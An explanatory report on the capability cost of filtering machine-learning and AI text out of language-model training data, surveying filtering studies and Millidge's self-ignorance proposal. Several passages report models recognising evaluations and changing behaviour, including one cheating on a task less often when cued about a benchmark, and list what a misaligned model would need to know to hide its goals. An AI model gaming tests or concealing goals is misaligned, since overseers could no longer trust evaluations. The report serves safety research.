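# The Capability Cost of Training Language Models Ignorant of Machine Learning

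## What it would mean for a language model not to know about machine learning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents and can then answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. Today's models can explain how a neural network learns, name the companies that build language models and describe the tests those companies run before a release. Much of this knowledge comes from ordinary documents that developers collected for other reasons. Since at least 2023, some AI safety researchers have proposed leaving those documents out of training so that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to understand what it is and how people train and test it, a condition called self-ignorance for short.

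A model that knows nothing about machine learning, the technique of getting programs to learn from data, can hardly help people who work on it, and may be worse at other tasks too. The companies that would have to act on the proposal sell what their models can do, so whether they could afford it depends largely on how much capability the models would lose.

### How a model comes to know about AI

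Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. In it, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the collection behind one open project, Marin. It began as 152 datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, mostly from crawls of the public web and archives of software, plus smaller sets of scientific papers, books and mathematics problems. Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

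A language model trained on a large amount of web text can learn about AI without anyone setting out to teach it. The web contains news stories about chatbots, novels with scheming computers, textbook chapters on neural networks and arguments about whether AI is dangerous. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) points to academic papers, tweets and code on GitHub that describe how developers train and test language models.

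Developers already delete a little of this. Marin's pipeline removes documents that share an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark (a standard test of ability), so that the model cannot memorize the answers. The filter deleted 13.66 billion tokens, about one in two thousand. Exact matching catches copied questions, but it would miss a paper that explains in its own words what a benchmark measures.

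The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that works through long tasks with tools. They use far less text than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their research models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text, then on only about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. But post-training also teaches a model about itself, because developers reward it for accurate statements about what it is. Anthropic uses a written "constitution" at various stages of training its Claude models, and Claude produces training data from it. In one passage, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.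 A developer who wanted a self-ignorant model would have to rewrite material like that as well as filter the web.

A finished model can also gain knowledge during a task through retrieval, which means giving it documents to read, for example through web search. Retrieval can supply information from after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has seen no training text, and it would also supply information that a filter had removed from the training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a test of web research leak on to the public web through papers, blog posts and code pages, where a model can find them during the test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models whose training data lacked text on biological threats, found that such a model can still use the missing knowledge when someone puts it in the prompt.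 A developer could therefore restore knowledge for a legitimate job, but a model with open web access could also find that knowledge when the developer wants it to remain ignorant.

A model can know how AI systems work without knowing that it is one. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Berglund and colleagues set three conditions for it: the model knows in technical detail how people develop, test and deploy models of its type, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition with the example of Brad Pitt losing his memory. He reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but does not look for it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Filtering the pretraining data mainly reduces the technical knowledge.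 The model may still get the rest from post-training or from clues in its task.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can use information it has only read about. They further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one named Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the model how Pangolin would reply to an everyday question. The prompt didn't mention German, and the training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The model failed when the training text repeated each description in a single wording, but began to succeed when the text restated each description in 300 different ways. Larger models did better. The experiment used a short period of extra training rather than pretraining, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that a model could more easily use popular facts about AI, which appear on the web in hundreds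 of wordings, than an obscure detail of one company's test, which may appear there once.

### Why some researchers want this ignorance

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it behaves safely. These tests are much less useful if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. A model that does not know how developers train and test it should be less able to do this.

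Some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema, who collected these figures, complains that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In a small and tentative trial described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when the prompt opened with a line about a benchmark of agent behaviour.

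OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what would happen if they behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was right or wrong. On this evidence, knowing what a particular test looks for matters more than knowing that tests exist, which favours a narrow filter over a broad one. Filtering might also widen the gap between tests and real use, because the largest gaps appeared in the models that most often voiced wrong guesses about a test's aim, and a more ignorant model might guess wrong more often.

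### Millidge's proposal and the objections to it

In May 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. ML is machine learning, and alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Millidge begins by listing what a model with the wrong goals would have to know to hide them. It would need to know that it is an AI in training, how training changes it, something of its own architecture, how training differs from later use, and what its overseers look for. If the overseers inspect its internal workings, it would also need to know that such methods exist and roughly how they work. A model trained on most of the internet could work out nearly all of this. Millidge thinks that a model trained without the relevant documents almost certainly could not, and so proposes data filtering, which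 removes chosen documents, or parts of them, from the training data before the model learns from them.

A crude filter would exclude all machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where much of the debate about alignment takes place. Millidge guesses that this would catch about 80% of the unwanted material. One company could do it alone, or several could agree to do it together. One reader replied that filtering entire sites was too crude to bring much benefit, and suggested having a language model search for a narrow set of topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

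Millidge suggests that developers can perhaps get "large safety gains at almost no general capability cost", because a few forums are a tiny fraction of a training set of trillions of tokens and removing them should have little effect. Millidge offers no experiment to support this. The post expects no serious harm to general ability from losing the forum posts, but it expressly does not extend that judgement to the machine-learning papers, which the proposal would also remove.

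Millidge lists four objections and answers each.

- Many researchers hope that AI systems will speed up alignment research. This is one part of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of building and studying AI systems. A model that has read no alignment research will make a poor assistant for it. Millidge would train the model without the material, check that it is safe, and only then train it further on alignment research under close watch. Even that model should not see the exact test procedures.
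- General ability may suffer. There is some evidence that training on code improves a model's reasoning, and machine-learning papers, which are also dense and carefully written, might do the same. Millidge would accept the loss. If it proved unbearable, developers might fill the gap with AI-written text on alignment that is plausible but subtly wrong.
- High-quality text is running short, and papers and forum posts are too good to waste. Millidge has the least sympathy for this one, since developers already discard good text for reasons such as copyright.
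- Some documents will slip through, and a very capable model might infer the rest. Millidge concedes that this may be true but doubts that filtering would have no effect, and thinks it worth trying because it costs so little.

The reply to the last objection assumes that a model can be kept ignorant of machine learning with little loss of other capabilities, but the objections about general ability and scarce text are arguments against that assumption.

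### Four scopes of ignorance

"Not knowing about machine learning" can mean several things, and the price changes a great deal from one to the next.

The narrowest filter removes only the details of particular tests and oversight methods. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) argues for withholding specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms from potentially dangerous models, but admits that the reasons rest heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. A model with this gap would still know how neural networks work, which companies build them and that those companies test their products. It could help an engineer train an image classifier, but it would not know, for example, how a given company monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

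A wider filter removes AI discourse, meaning non-technical text about AI systems, their makers and their behaviour, including news, fiction and safety debate. Tice and colleagues removed most AI discourse from a model's training data but kept basic knowledge of AI. Their list of blocked terms also covered hostile non-human minds in fiction, such as the computer HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. A model trained without AI discourse could still write the code that trains a neural network, but it might be unable to name any company that sells AI systems or explain why people worry about them.

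Machine-learning knowledge is technical knowledge of how people build, train, test and run neural networks. A model without it would still know the calculus, probability and programming from which the field grew, but not how they combine into a system like itself. If its training data still included newspapers, it would also know that chatbots exist and that people use them. A developer who wanted the model to be thoroughly ignorant of itself would therefore have to remove both the technical writing and the wider discourse about AI. Millidge's crude version does not quite do this, because it leaves in news and novels.

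The broadest option is to train only on text from before some past date. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2011 would know nothing of ChatGPT or the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, but it would also know nothing of any later event, law, medicine or programming tool. Its training text could still include HAL 9000, which dates from 1968, and decades-old textbook explanations of simple neural networks. A cutoff can also exclude something much narrower. Anthropic ran experiments on two Claude models that it had pretrained before publishing a particular test scenario, so it could guarantee that neither knew of the scenario without filtering anything.

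### Measuring the cost

Capability cost is the drop in useful performance that comes from withholding knowledge, with each use counted according to how much it matters. As a formula:

C = Σ w(u) × [p(u, full model) − p(u, ignorant model)]

The sum runs over all uses u. The weight w(u) measures how much a use matters, for instance by its share of revenue, and the weights add up to 1. Performance p is the share of tasks within a use that the model does acceptably. The two models should differ only in the missing text.

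The sum has two parts. Direct loss is worse performance on tasks about the removed subject, such as debugging the training of a neural network. Spillover loss is worse performance on everything else, for example if a model reasoned less well about contracts because it had never read a machine-learning paper. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Use | Weight | Full model | Ignorant model | Contribution to C |
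| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and office work | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ordinary programming | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| Questions about AI | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Here C is 0.059, against a weighted performance of 0.85 for the full model, so the ignorant model loses about 7% of its usefulness. Nearly all of that (0.055) is direct loss. But writing and ordinary programming together have 85% of the weight, so if performance on each fell by six and a half points, that would reduce weighted performance as much as the two direct losses combined. A small spillover, hard to detect on any one benchmark, could therefore outweigh a collapse in machine-learning engineering.

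The weights matter just as much. Suppose an AI company uses the same two models in-house and gives machine-learning engineering a weight of 0.50, ordinary programming 0.25, writing 0.20 and questions about AI 0.05. C rises to about 0.27, even though the scores in the table stay the same.

Supplying the knowledge another way lowers C but adds other expenses. If web search raised the ignorant model's score on questions about AI from 0.60 to 0.85, C would fall to 0.034. The developer would then have to add the price of the searches, the extra text the model must process and the work of controlling what it may read. If these came to 0.010 in the same units, the total would be 0.044. Tice and colleagues similarly include in their "safety tax" both the difficulty of implementing a technique and the ability it destroys.

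The formula does not capture that a firm wanting one model for all its work may drop a model that fails at a single important task, however good its average. The harder problem is getting scores for the ignorant model. No known experiment has trained a strong model with no knowledge of machine learning, so the scores for a model that ignorant have to be inferred from results on smaller models, narrower filters and other subjects.

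## How a subject is filtered out of training data, and what else goes with it

Researchers have trained several language models without text about medicine, or about the biology and chemistry relevant to weapons, and measured what else the models lost. A developer who wanted to remove machine learning would follow the same procedure and could make the same kinds of mistakes.

### From a definition to a filtered model

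The developer first decides what counts as the subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and defined it mainly to match the topics of three medical tests. Their definition included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology but not psychiatry, epidemiology or health policy, so text on the excluded topics stayed in the training data. Another team could reasonably have defined medicine differently and ended up with a model that knew different things.

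Next the developer needs labelled examples. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers on biology relevant to biological threats and 66,360 on ordinary biology. Most of the web doesn't read like a scientific paper, so they had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. They had another model label about 75,000 web documents as relevant or irrelevant.

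The developer can use the examples to write a blocklist of telltale terms, train a classifier, or do both. For their blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick technical terms out of the threat-related papers and kept 6,178 of them, such as "canarypox virus". At least 40% of a term's appearances had to be in those papers rather than in ordinary biology. Even so, the list included "bioinformatics", which covers a great deal of harmless computational work. They treated any document with two or more listed terms as suspect.

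A classifier is a model that reads a passage and estimates the probability that it belongs to the subject. It has to be small, because it may have to read trillions of tokens. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six ways to identify text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it from training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best on a set of artificial test documents but cost too much to run on everything, so they used a much smaller model. When they added Sonnet as a second check on what the small model flagged, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer therefore can't judge a filter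 by its test score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data to see whether the filter works.

The developer also sets a threshold, the probability above which a document is removed. *Deep Ignorance* set it at 0.0105, so it removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. This removed 4.96% of the documents in the last, higher-quality stage of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

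Finally, the developer deletes what the filter flagged and trains a model from scratch. Filtering works better when it starts at the beginning of training. When Rathi and Radford started 40% of the way through, the filter was about ten times less effective. Filtering takes little computing power compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues ran the blocklist first and then ran the classifier only on the documents the list had caught, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

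The Anthropic team and O'Brien's team both made up for the deleted text, so their filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts. This is the right way to isolate the effect of losing a subject, but it doesn't measure the effect of having less text. A developer who already uses all the good text available would face both effects, because there would be none left to replace what was deleted.

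### Misses and false alarms

If 1% of a 1-trillion-token corpus concerns the subject, a filter that catches 95% of those 10 billion tokens removes 9.5 billion and leaves 0.5 billion. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 billion, it removes 19.8 billion unrelated tokens. About two thirds of the removed text then has nothing to do with the subject, even though the filter classifies 98% of all tokens correctly. This happens because the subject is so rare that a small error rate on the rest of the corpus affects more text than the subject contains.

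A lower threshold catches more of the subject but also wrongly flags more text. For the second column below, we assume that it catches 99% and wrongly flags 6%.

| Billions of tokens | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant, removed | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Relevant, left in | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Innocent, removed | 19.8 | 59.4 |

The lower threshold removes another 0.4 billion relevant tokens and another 39.6 billion innocent ones, or 99 innocent tokens for each relevant one.

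A filter mostly makes mistakes on text that resembles its target. If the 19.8 billion tokens lost by mistake were spread evenly, every other subject would lose 2%, which would hardly matter. But suppose three quarters of them come from one neighbouring subject with 50 billion tokens in all. That subject loses 30% of its text, while the rest of the corpus loses about 0.5%. An average over many benchmarks could easily miss this damage.

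The text the filter misses also matters, because half a billion tokens is roughly 5,000 books' worth. How much a model could learn from that text depends on what it contains and, if the Pangolin experiment is a guide, on how many different wordings of each fact remain in it.

Real filters make many mistakes of both kinds. On labelled test documents, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was relevant. On the main body of web text, it flagged 8.42% of documents. When the team removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rated more likely than not to be relevant, the share removed was 0.94%. If that is roughly the true share of relevant documents, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist flagged were irrelevant.

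Even the gentler, two-step filter removed some documents that had little to do with biology. *Deep Ignorance* lists a news story about oil prices that mentioned Covid, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to disguise .NET code. Most of the filter's removals from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were probably mistakes.

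### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering out a subject is hard partly because few documents are about only one thing. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and left medical passages scattered through the rest of the corpus. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead.

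No one has a large stock of text with every token labelled, so the researchers had to produce the labels. They started with a sparse autoencoder built for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They had one Claude model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones, then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

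A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread outwards to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, until no more qualified. This second step is meant to catch whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", for example, all three words should be filtered out, even though only "catheter" is a medical term.

Running this over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on that sample. The classifier reads the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can appear in a passage about influenza or one about computer security. It still disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

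They then withheld the flagged tokens in two ways. In the milder one, the model could read the tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter one, they replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models equally ignorant of medicine, those trained with the token filter predicted biology papers better than those trained with the document filter. Biology is the subject that filtering out medicine is most likely to affect by accident, so this is good evidence that finer-grained filtering preserves more related knowledge.

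The study's headline figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Rathi and Radford worked out that an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the factor was only about 30.

Within the range tested, the slowdown grew with model size, so larger models did not make up for the missing text. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses. The figure measures only how thoroughly the filter removed medicine, not how much other knowledge it removed.

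The filtered models still answered medical questions they knew little about. Asked how adults usually get botulism, one named bullying, peer pressure and social media. A model without machine-learning knowledge might give equally fluent but wrong answers about how a chatbot works, which a customer could find worse than a refusal. But a developer can probably train it to decline such questions. After training to refuse health questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered other requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

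### What happened to general ability

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage of pretraining, but in the last stage, which has much more scientific text, it removed only documents that both the blocklist and the classifier flagged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get about 25% on the threat-related questions.

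| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat-related biology (no answer choices shown) | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

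Both filters reduced scores on this test of threat-related knowledge almost to the level of guessing, though less completely when the model could see the answer choices. The strong filter lowered the general average by about half a point, and the weak filter raised it by almost two. That gain isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model, because it comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, an erratic test. Two of the team's models gained 8 to 10 points on LAMBADA after some extra training on multiple-choice questions. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is more informative, because MMLU tests the sort of factual knowledge that careless filtering would remove. The weak filter avoided nearly all of that loss.

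Rathi and Radford's results look similar. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not noticeably change them in other sciences or the humanities.

The Anthropic trial had a smaller effect on its target. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% relative reduction, because guessing would score 25% and the filter removed 2.9 points of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. At that filtering threshold they found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

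These results suggest that a developer can remove a specialised subject and lose about a point elsewhere, but the models tested were weak by current standards. An MMLU score of 45% on four-choice questions shows modest knowledge, and the studies couldn't detect damage to skills the models never had, such as finishing a day-long programming task. O'Brien and colleagues warn that deleting so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't pick up. Differences of a point are also hard to tell from chance when a team trains only one or two models of each kind, so these studies could have missed a small loss elsewhere.

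### Narrow filters, broad filters

Anthropic decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, publicly explained why in 2026. Removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check a finished model's inputs and outputs.

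O'Brien replied that the field needed more evidence than this before giving up on filtering. O'Brien asked how much dangerous knowledge had fallen compared with closely related harmless knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several steps. O'Brien also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run the broad experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another question was what had replaced the deleted documents. In the work for *Deep Ignorance*, adding extra text on general biology had prevented most of the damage to knowledge of harmless biology. O'Brien nonetheless agreed that precise cuts would be difficult with simple filters.

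The published numbers give each of them some support. The 2.9-point drop in Anthropic's trial fits Wei's account of small effects. *Deep Ignorance* got much closer to complete ignorance, but its blocklist was a broad filter in practice, deleting about nine times as many documents as were probably relevant. The model lost little capability because there was plenty of other text to replace them, including harmless biology.

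They also had different aims. O'Brien's team measured whether a small model could recall facts, while Wei asked whether a strong model with search tools would be any help to someone building a weapon. That is far harder to prevent, and Wei's pessimism about it seems well founded.

This argument applies only partly to self-ignorance, because a developer can switch off web access during a safety test, and the aim is to keep the model from recognising or gaming the test rather than to make it useless on a whole science. Wei made a similar exception, allowing that filtering might be worthwhile against misaligned models, for example by removing papers on AI control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it is working against its overseers). Few people outside AI safety need those papers, but many need papers on how to train a neural network.

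### Why machine learning is a harder subject

Terms like "catheter" and "canarypox virus" rarely have other meanings, but machine learning took most of its everyday words from other fields: model, training, weights, layer, attention, loss, kernel, agent. A blocklist limited to terms that are often used for machine learning would have to leave out nearly all of these. It could include "backpropagation", but it would miss plain-language explanations that avoid technical terms. Adding the common words would also remove articles about fitness and fashion.

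A classifier that reads the surrounding words would do better, as it does with "virus". But some terms mean the same thing inside and outside machine learning. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, is the same calculation when an engineer uses it to refine the shape of a wing. Logistic regression is both a simple classifier taught in machine-learning courses and a standard tool in epidemiology. A developer who keeps such material to preserve the model's skill at engineering and statistics also leaves in a good part of the explanation of how the model was trained.

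Machine learning also appears in documents on other subjects. One text that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed explains how to study proteins in prostate cancer, and recommends machine-learning algorithms for finding the important ones. A document filter aimed at machine learning might also delete that text, along with much other recent science that uses machine learning. A token filter could remove the one sentence about algorithms and keep the rest, so the case for filtering tokens instead of whole documents is even stronger for machine learning than for medicine.

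The largest gap in the evidence concerns code. The three studies removed medicine, biology and weapons knowledge, which involve little code, so their steady scores on other subjects are almost no evidence of what happens when the deleted text is full of it. A project that trains a neural network also contains examples of ordinary programming, such as reading files, handling errors, drawing charts and running tests. Deleting the whole project removes those examples too, while deleting only the machine-learning lines may leave a program that uses variables it never defines. Nobody has published a test of token filtering on code, and it might work worse there than on prose.

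A capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed. Much of medicine consists of facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as which drug treats which infection. The core of machine learning is compact by comparison, and a model that knows calculus, probability and programming knows enough to derive gradient descent, as people first did. So a filter for the whole field could harm the model's other capabilities more than a medical filter would, while being less effective at keeping the model ignorant of its subject.

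A model could not, however, deduce from calculus what a particular company's deception test looks like or which of the model's outputs the company monitors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small set of documents, and fails on diffuse tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Test details are clearly precise knowledge of this sort. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to such material, including text on how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, but did not test this.

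The results from medicine and biology are therefore a fair guide to the narrowest filter, and suggest that it would reduce a model's other capabilities very little. They probably underestimate the losses from filtering out machine learning as a whole, especially in programming and statistics. That broader filter would also remove a large amount of text, because it would take out technical material as well as the AI discourse that Tice and colleagues filtered out.

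## General ability after text about AI is removed

Developers can filter out medicine or weapons biology with little loss elsewhere, but text about AI is more scattered and overlaps with more of what people use a model for. The closest experiment so far is *Alignment Pretraining*, published by Tice and colleagues in January 2026. They removed most text about AI from one model's training data and compared that model with one trained on the full data, mainly to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They also gave both models seven general tests, and the scores are the best available measurement of how much general ability a model loses when text about AI is removed.

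### What the filter removed

Both models had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages, and then on another 50 billion in a late stage called midtraining. The midtraining text was mostly longer or better web documents, plus 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the format of the tests.

The filter used a blocklist of 685 terms. It removed any document that contained the name of an AI company or safety organisation, the name of a fictional machine such as Skynet, or one of 151 general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". It also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from any of several lists of worrying words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". This rule could easily remove a report on a robot football match because it mentioned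 goals. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms to miss as little as possible. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AIs or other non-human minds behaving badly or in conflict with people. They aimed for a list that caught all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. The list removed, for example, a podcast transcript, much of which advertises a course on professional networking. The team thinks such a crude list is probably unsuitable for a commercial training run.

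They describe the filtered model as keeping basic knowledge of AI, but it may have kept less than they suggest. The terms that most often triggered the blocklist were technical, including "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers". An introduction to neural networks will almost always use that phrase, so the filter must have deleted a lot of plain technical explanation along with news and fiction. None of the seven tests measures what the filtered model still knew about AI. The model was probably somewhere between one without AI discourse and one without machine-learning knowledge.

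Post-training may also have given the filtered model some of the missing knowledge about AI. Both models were trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations, about 300,000 of which came from logs of real chats with ChatGPT. The filtered model had therefore probably been trained on some discussion of AI before it was tested.

To keep the amount of training equal, the team replaced the removed text with second copies of documents that had passed the filter. In pretraining, the filtered model saw 453.5 billion distinct tokens instead of 500 billion. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of losing both a subject and about a tenth of the distinct text.

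### Scores on general tests

The table gives each model's score after post-training, in per cent.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 53 | 53 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 35 | 35 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 66 | 65 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 11 | 10 |
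| CUTE (spelling and letters within words) | 33 | 28 |
| Average | 49 | 48 |

Half of the total drop comes from CUTE, a spelling test. This part of the drop looks like chance, since there is no obvious reason why removing articles about AI would make a model worse at spelling. Tice and colleagues trained three more models on the filtered data, adding AI-written documents about well-behaved AI at different stages, and these scored 30, 32 and 31 on CUTE. One model trained on the unfiltered data, plus extra documents about misbehaving AI, scored only 26.

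Those additional models also allow three more comparisons between filtered and unfiltered data. These are the averages over the same seven tests:

| When the team added text about well-behaved AI | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 49 | 48 |
| Throughout training | 45 | 47 |
| In midtraining only | 47 | 48 |
| In a short extra stage after midtraining | 47 | 48 |

The filtered model did better in three of the four pairs. This is weak evidence that filtering helps, because some of the models share a pretraining run and scores on single tests vary widely. PIQA scores ranged from 54 to 69 across all eleven models tested. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Chance variation could easily mask a true loss of one or two points, but not a loss of ten points on every test.

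The tests leave out the subjects where a loss is most likely. None of them requires the model to write a program. MMLU has a section on machine learning, but it is one of 57 subjects, so a 20-point drop there would lower the average by only about a third of a point. The main stage of pretraining also used web pages rather than a large collection of software, so the filter did not have to handle the code that makes machine learning hard to separate from ordinary programming.

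Both models were also weak. They solved 35% of the problems on GSM8K, while OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, solved 86%. Tice and colleagues compare their models to Llama 2, which came out in 2023. If text about machine learning helps a model with long chains of reasoning, this experiment could not have detected the loss from removing it, because neither model could reason well.

### Whether machine-learning papers are unusually good training text

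In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Millidge says such an effect on reasoning is possible. The DCLM experiment provides little evidence about this because it removed web pages rather than a collection of papers. But several other teams have measured what scientific papers contribute.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Data Darwinism Part I*. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on web text, mathematics and code, leaving out scientific books and papers. They then continued training for 600 billion tokens, using either the same kinds of data or a mixture that was half science.

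Qin and colleagues found that training on raw scientific text made almost no difference, even on questions they had drawn from the same kind of literature. Using a language model to delete reference lists and repair broken equations raised the average score by 0.38 points. When a large model also rewrote papers to spell out skipped steps and explain technical terms, the total gain reached 1.36 points. The researchers think raw papers teach a model little because experts write them for other experts and leave out most of the reasoning.

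This favours Millidge's proposal if a developer trains on unedited papers. A developer who has papers rewritten first gains more from them and would lose more by filtering them out. In the main comparison, the half-science mixture with cleaned and rewritten text beat the ordinary mixture by 2.12 points in the smaller model and 2.95 in the larger one, across more than 20 tests. The advantage was still growing when training ended. Frontier models are far larger and train for much longer, so they might benefit more.

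Even so, those two or three points are the gain from the whole scientific collection, which covered nine broad disciplines. Machine learning is part of one of them, computer science. Removing machine-learning papers would lose only a small fraction of that gain unless they are much more instructive than papers in physics or chemistry, which nobody seems to have tested. Some of the gain probably also comes from the model that rewrites the papers, since a better one added another 0.52 points. A developer could use the same model to rewrite papers on other subjects.

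Earlier results offer limited support for the same conclusion. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes experiments in which two models were trained further on only arXiv papers. They got no better at mathematics, and worse on some tests, even though mathematics is where dense technical writing would seem most likely to help. But developers normally mix such papers with other text, which these experiments did not do, and the larger model had only 7 billion parameters.

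*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, also tested whether traditional high-quality sources improve filtered web text. It replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, Stack Exchange answers and software. This helped when the web text was poor, but it lowered average scores by about a point when the web text was DCLM. Because the five sources were added together, the result doesn't show the effect of the arXiv papers alone.

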